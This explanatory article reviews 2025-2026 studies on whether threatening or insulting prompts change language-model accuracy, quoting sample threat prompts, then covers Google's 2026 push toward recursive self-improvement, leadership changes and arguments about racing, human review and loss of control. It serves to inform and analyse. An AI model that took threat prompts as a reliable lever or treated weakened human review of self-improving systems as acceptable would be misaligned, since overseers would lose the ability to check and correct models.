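Threats could plausibly improve a language model's answers because the model learns from human writing, and people may well answer more carefully when the stakes are high. Threats could equally make the answers worse, because the model might classify a threat as attempted misuse and respond more cautiously, or the extra words might interfere with the task.

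Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues tested Brin's claim in 2025, in the third of their Prompting Science Reports. They added threats or offers of a tip to difficult questions from two standard tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Neither generally changed a model's overall score significantly. Some wordings considerably changed the results on individual questions, but the researchers found it hard to predict whether a given prompt would help or harm.

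Some evidence supports Brin's claim. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models performed better under threat. It presents this as a correlation, however, because the gains might have come from longer or more complex prompts rather than from the threats.

A widely repeated result about rudeness also seemed to support Brin's claim about threats. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each asked in five tones. The model got 84.8% right when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a difference of two answers out of 50. When Dobariya and Kumar repeated the test in February 2026, the gap shrank to 0.4 percentage points. The study tested insults, which are not the same as threats.

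Dobariya and Kumar (2026) then tested actual threats in a larger study with the same main title. They took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, and gave all 570 to four models ten times in each of seven tones. One of the threatening prompts was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) reports a test run two months later, which used the same questions and models with new wording and told the models to show their reasoning. This time the threat was to wipe the model's environment and terminate it permanently. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a threat replaced a neutral prompt.

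| Model | May 2026 study | July 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |

For three of the four models, the effect changed direction between the studies. That would be very surprising if threats had a reliable effect of their own, so the wording and the answer format probably matter more than the threat. In May the neutral prompt was the bare question, so a threat also added irrelevant text, and some threats came with insults. In July all the prompts were of similar length, but the threat also included an instruction to answer "instantly", which might make the model careless. A rude prompt in the July study, which included an instruction not to waste time, had that effect on Flash Lite. In most of the 25 cases where the rude prompt led to a wrong answer and the neutral prompt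 did not, the model picked a plausible but wrong option, often after a shortcut in its reasoning.

Ten repetitions can also make the small differences look more reliable than they are. Repeating the same 570 questions shows how much a model's answers vary between runs, but not whether the result would hold for other questions. Flash Lite gave identical results every time, so its ten runs are no more informative than one. A change of 1.3 points is only seven or eight questions, but GPT-5-nano's fall of 11.1 points in May is about 63 questions and hard to attribute to chance. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that the model treated hostility as a sign of misuse and spent its effort on caution, but they call this explanation speculative.

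Research on hostile prompts in general also gives Brin's claim little support. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2025) made 36 comparisons between very rude prompts and neutral or very polite ones, on models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The very rude prompt did worse in 27 and better in five. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) tested seven models, and five were most accurate with the plain prompt. In six of the seven, random changes to the wording lowered accuracy more than mildly abusive language did, which suggests that much of the harm from a hostile prompt may come from the clutter it adds.

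These results are enough to reject the claim that all models tend to do better under threat, at least for exam-style questions. They do not rule out that threats worked on older models, and they do not cover the frontier models of late 2026, because the newest threat studies used small or ageing ones. They also do not cover the kind of work the host in Miami described, where a model runs hundreds of searches and decides when to stop. A threat might make more difference there than on a multiple-choice question, but it could also just make the model work longer. In the July study, threats made Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers 18% longer and Flash Lite's 31% longer, and both models got fewer questions right.

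Asking a model to reason step by step, a trick Brin called the dumbest thing ever, seems more likely to help than threatening it. Flash Lite scored 71% with a neutral prompt in May and 88% in July, when the instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning. That rise is far larger than any gain from a threat in either study, though other changes to the prompt may account for part of it.

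## The 2026 push for self-improving AI and the objections to racing

Six months after Brin said at I/O that Google intended to build the first AGI, the company released Gemini 3 and briefly overtook its rivals, until updates from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put it behind again. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) draws on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Four of them said Google's bureaucracy had slowed its releases. Two said a computing shortage and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too little computing power for areas such as coding. Google declined to comment on these claims, but Pichai told Wall Street analysts in July that the company would keep building infrastructure to relieve the shortage of TPUs.

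### The April memo and the coding team

In April 2026, around the time Anthropic previewed a powerful model called Claude Mythos, Brin spoke to hundreds of employees at a town hall and urged Google DeepMind to move faster, according to one of Cai's unnamed sources. He also wrote in a memo to Google's AI engineers and researchers that, to win "the final sprint", they had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and turn Google's models into "primary developers" of finished code. Agentic execution here means a model's ability to carry out a multi-step task by itself, such as writing a program, testing it and fixing the faults. TechRadar took the memo quotes from The Information, a technology news site. Brin had used similar language fourteen months earlier, when he called the contest the final race.

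Google DeepMind also formed a "strike team" to improve its coding models. McNamee reports in *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* that Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously run pre-training, led the team, and that, according to a source, Brin and Kavukcuoglu were both directly involved. The team worked on long programming tasks, in which a model has to read many files and work out what the user wants. It trained models on Google's own code. Google cannot release those models because they would reveal trade secrets, but it can use them to help build models that it does release.

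Statements from Anthropic and Google suggest how far Google was behind in using AI to write code. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in January that the company used AI to write "pretty much 100%" of its code. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in February that coding agents wrote around half of Google's. The companies may not be counting the same thing, since a programmer who accepts an AI's suggestions is also writing code with AI. The figures also don't show how much faster either company works.

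Brin wanted to make internal agents mandatory for multi-step tasks, according to heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*, and Google tracked how much its staff used the coding tools. Requiring and tracking use was a way to get reluctant engineers to try the tools, but it rewards use whether or not they help. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) described leaders who were anxious about losing business customers to Anthropic and were trying to unite several coding projects. Google therefore had a commercial reason to catch up, besides Brin's interest in self-improving AI.

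### Why coding agents could lead to self-improving AI

Richard Socher, who founded a company to build self-improving AI, summarized the basic idea as "AI is code, and AI can code" (Axios, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026). Researchers write programs to prepare the training data, train the model and test the result. A model that can write a few lines on request saves them some typing, but an agent that can work alone for hours can take over a whole experiment, from writing the code to reporting the outcome. If AI can also solve mathematical problems and decide which experiments to run, it could do much of a researcher's job, and a company could run thousands of copies to work on the next model.

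Automating programming may not be enough to produce self-improving AI, because programming is only part of the work. If programming takes half the time needed to develop a model and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% of the original time, with 5% for programming and 50% for everything else. Even instant programming would only halve the time. To go further, AI would also have to speed up the other half. That half includes choosing good experiments and waiting for chips to run them, and Google was short of chips.

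For what Brin calls a "takeoff," the gains would also have to repeat. If each model cut the time needed to build its successor by a tenth, a six-month cycle would shrink to about two months after ten generations. If AI cut the time only once, Google would work faster from then on but would not keep accelerating.

People use the term recursive self-improvement for very different stages of AI development. Cai defines it as the point at which the technology can improve without human intervention. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a conference in Berkeley at the start of August 2026 that full recursive self-improvement would mean a model redesigning its entire architecture and developing new models by itself. He said the technology was far from that, but models already helped design parts of other models. He compared this to using steam engines to build the next generation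 of steam engines, as 鲍 reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. At the same event, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI expected recursive self-improvement in 2027 or 2028.

### How much Brin steered

At AGI House in June 2026, Brin described his part in this work as being a "rabble rouser" who pushed Kavukcuoglu and the Gemini team, and he admitted that Google had been late on coding. He said he had spent less time with Google's new video model than his audience had because he was, as Montti quotes him, "deep into self-improvement game".

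One unnamed source went further, telling Cai that Brin had used his implicit power as a co-founder to push resources towards particular areas, including recursive self-improvement. Google declined to answer questions about his involvement or make him available for an interview. The claim is consistent with what Brin says about himself and the votes he holds, but it comes from one person, and Cai doesn't say how many staff or chips were involved.

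Google might also have made the same choice without Brin. Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* that Sekhon called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending on data centres. Google was spending about $200 billion that year, and Sekhon admitted that revenue from AI could not yet support spending on this scale. As a strategy chief who has to justify this spending, he has good reason to talk up its potential benefits. Still, he made the claim publicly and under his own name, which shows that Brin was not alone at Google in betting on self-improvement.

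On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a change of leadership at Google DeepMind in a message, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair, with fewer management duties, and Kavukcuoglu took over, with the final say on major decisions. Vinyals and Jeff Dean, Gemini's original technical leads, left to found a startup. Alphabet's shares fell 4% that day. At a staff meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that daily work would stay the same but several non-technical teams would move from the laboratory into Google's corporate structure.

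The announcement largely made official an arrangement that already existed. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had already overseen model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. One source did say that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing, but the other accounts weaken the case that Brin was replacing a cautious scientist with an ally. Hassabis's laboratory was also already under intense competitive pressure. In June he called the competition "ferocious" and said that colleagues with 20 or 30 years' experience had never seen such an intense environment, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*.

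In September Business Insider published a fuller account of Brin's influence, based on eight current and former employees. Fischer (2026), in *Fundador do Google retorna à empresa para tentar "salvar" o Gemini*, reports that Brin had set up a command centre in a small former staff kitchen in Google's Gradient Canopy building in Mountain View. He and important members of the Gemini team had desks there, Kavukcuoglu also worked there, and Google had moved coding teams nearby. The employees said that Brin took a direct part in technical and strategic decisions. This supports Cai's account of his influence, though some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets. The shared workspace is also consistent with the advice in Brin's 2025 memo that people on the same project should sit together.

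### Gemini 4 and the "treadmill"

By August Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because internal tests showed it still trailed rivals in areas such as coding, according to two of Cai's sources. Google then released four Gemini 4 models, called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes them as variants that trade speed against depth in different ways. They put Google back among the makers of the strongest public models, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. However, all four belong to one generation and probably shared much of their development.

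At a round-table discussion about Argon in October, Brin said that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that Google was starting to get on the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement. He thought the earlier Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line, had already shown signs of this. IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声：AI正开始“自己造自己”* (2026) summarises Google's safety report on Argon and Brin's remarks from Business Insider. In the report, Google wrote that AI agents could now do most of the production coding and bug fixing, but that a person still had to review each change before it went in.

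That same week the firm Gladstone AI reported that most of the researchers it had interviewed, from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, thought recursive self-improvement might begin within three to 12 months. Brin said it was already beginning. Both could be right if the researchers meant a more independent kind of AI, since people at Google still reviewed the code.

Two statements from Google DeepMind are harder to reconcile. In October, an audit by the laboratory found no measurable speedup in AI progress. In an interview the Financial Times published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities and faster releases (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He also credited it with Google's better position against its competitors (Faridi, *Google DeepMind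 Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

Both could be right, because the audit was about the pace of progress, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining what had contributed to particular models. AI may write most of the code without changing the overall pace much if researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips. AI might also have kept progress steady as new improvements became harder to find, in which case Gemini 4 would have been worse without it even though progress didn't speed up. A modest speedup is also hard to detect when a company releases only a few major models a year. Most of the Gemini 4 models came out after the middle of October, so the pace may have changed since then.

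But Kavukcuoglu may have exaggerated. He had been in charge for less than four months and was explaining a success to a financial newspaper, and his company's own strategy chief had tied its spending to self-improvement. His account is good evidence that Google uses AI throughout its research, but much weaker evidence of the accelerating loop that Brin called takeoff. Faisal notes that Kavukcuoglu did not go so far as to claim that the loop runs by itself.

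### The race argument

According to the race argument, developers who compete to be first will give less time and care to safety. Suppose two companies each need three more months to test a new model, and each believes that the first to release will win most of the customers. If both run the tests, neither falls behind. But a company that skips them gets ahead of a rival that runs them and keeps level with one that doesn't, so each has a reason to skip them whatever the other does. Both then release untested models, although both would have preferred that everyone test. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would also fall on outsiders, so a company that counts only its own losses will accept more risk than the public would.

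Self-improving AI strengthens the argument in two ways. If a small lead grows with each generation, a company that delays by three months loses far more than a few sales. And if a model helps to build its successor, an unnoticed fault may carry over to the new model and be harder to find there.

The argument depends on safety work being slow and on customers not punishing carelessness. Carelessness sometimes badly hurts a company, as the failure of Gemini's image generator in 2024 showed. Competition also does not always lead companies to rush a release. Google delayed a model by two months in 2026, though it did so because the model was not good enough to compete. A harder test would be whether a company delays a model that beats its rivals but has a safety problem customers cannot see.

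Many warnings about self-improving AI are not aimed at Brin or Google. IT之家 mentions AI researchers who fear that, without adequate safeguards, people could gradually lose control of a technology that improves itself quickly. Axios warned in January that the approach brings AI closer to real-world complexity, where errors and misuse are much harder to contain.

The critics in Cai's report are unnamed employees whose complaint is narrower and specifically about Google. Some feared that Google DeepMind was losing its independence and its protection against commercial interests. Staff under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to their projects. This is partly a complaint about racing, because a laboratory that concentrates on its next model has less room for research that won't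 improve that model, which may include some safety research. But Cai reports no allegation that Brin or Kavukcuoglu told anyone to cut safety tests.

### Replies to the argument

Google's main answer is that people stay involved. According to 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said in the same Financial Times interview that Google would not completely give up human supervision, to prevent a loss of control over AI far more capable than people. The rule that a person must review each code change provides some of this supervision, and it can catch bugs and perhaps sabotage.

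But "not completely" could describe anything from close inspection to an occasional glance. As agents write more of the code, review becomes the slowest step, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to review less carefully. Even a careful reviewer can confirm that a training program does what its author intended without learning how the trained model will behave, because that behaviour comes from weights that nobody wrote by hand. Google would also need to test the finished model, and according to the race argument, companies will shorten that testing.

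Another reply is that rivals would go ahead anyway, so a pause by Google would only give them the lead. There is plenty of evidence that rivals would go ahead. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left the startup Thinking Machines Lab to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, and that Socher's company, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Another startup, Discovery Loop, plans to use its automated research system to improve its own AI first.

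Yet Google is supplying Discovery Loop with money and computing power, so it is helping to create some of the competition that this reply presents as inevitable. Every other company can make the same excuse. Google's decisions also affect how fast its rivals move, as Brin implied at I/O when he said that each company's advances encourage the others. The reply gives Google a good reason not to stop alone, but also to seek an agreement that covers everyone.

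Supporters of speed also point to the technology's potential benefits. Socher believes that closing the loop properly could help humanity by automating the scientific method. If AI will find treatments for deadly diseases, many people could die because of a year's delay. This is the most serious reply to calls for caution, but a delay may do less harm than it seems. Axios points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion in the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, since companies must redesign their work and governments must develop expertise. If hospitals need ten years to adopt a discovery, making it three months earlier would help patients less than speeding up its adoption. A serious accident could also set back the benefits by much more than three months.

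### Brin and OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, the day after Kavukcuoglu's interview appeared, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

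This directly answers the race argument, because a company that stops at a shared limit keeps its place, provided that the others stop too and somebody can check. OpenAI's proposal also limits how capable AI may be, whereas Google's promise of supervision is about who takes part in building it. A company could have people review every line of code and still build a model that exceeded the limit.

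Brin's reported remarks on self-improvement in 2026 mostly favor speed. He urged staff to win a sprint, and at AGI House he said that "everybody is pretty focused on accelerating the growth in AI right now". He was describing the industry, but he did not sound troubled. Still, he had promised shareholders care and humility in 2018, and someone who wants to win could still accept a limit that binds every competitor. OpenAI's leaders also want to win, and their company had recently hired Weng to work on the same kind of AI. But Altman and Brockman named a condition under which they would hold back, while Brin's memos to staff set a goal of catching up.
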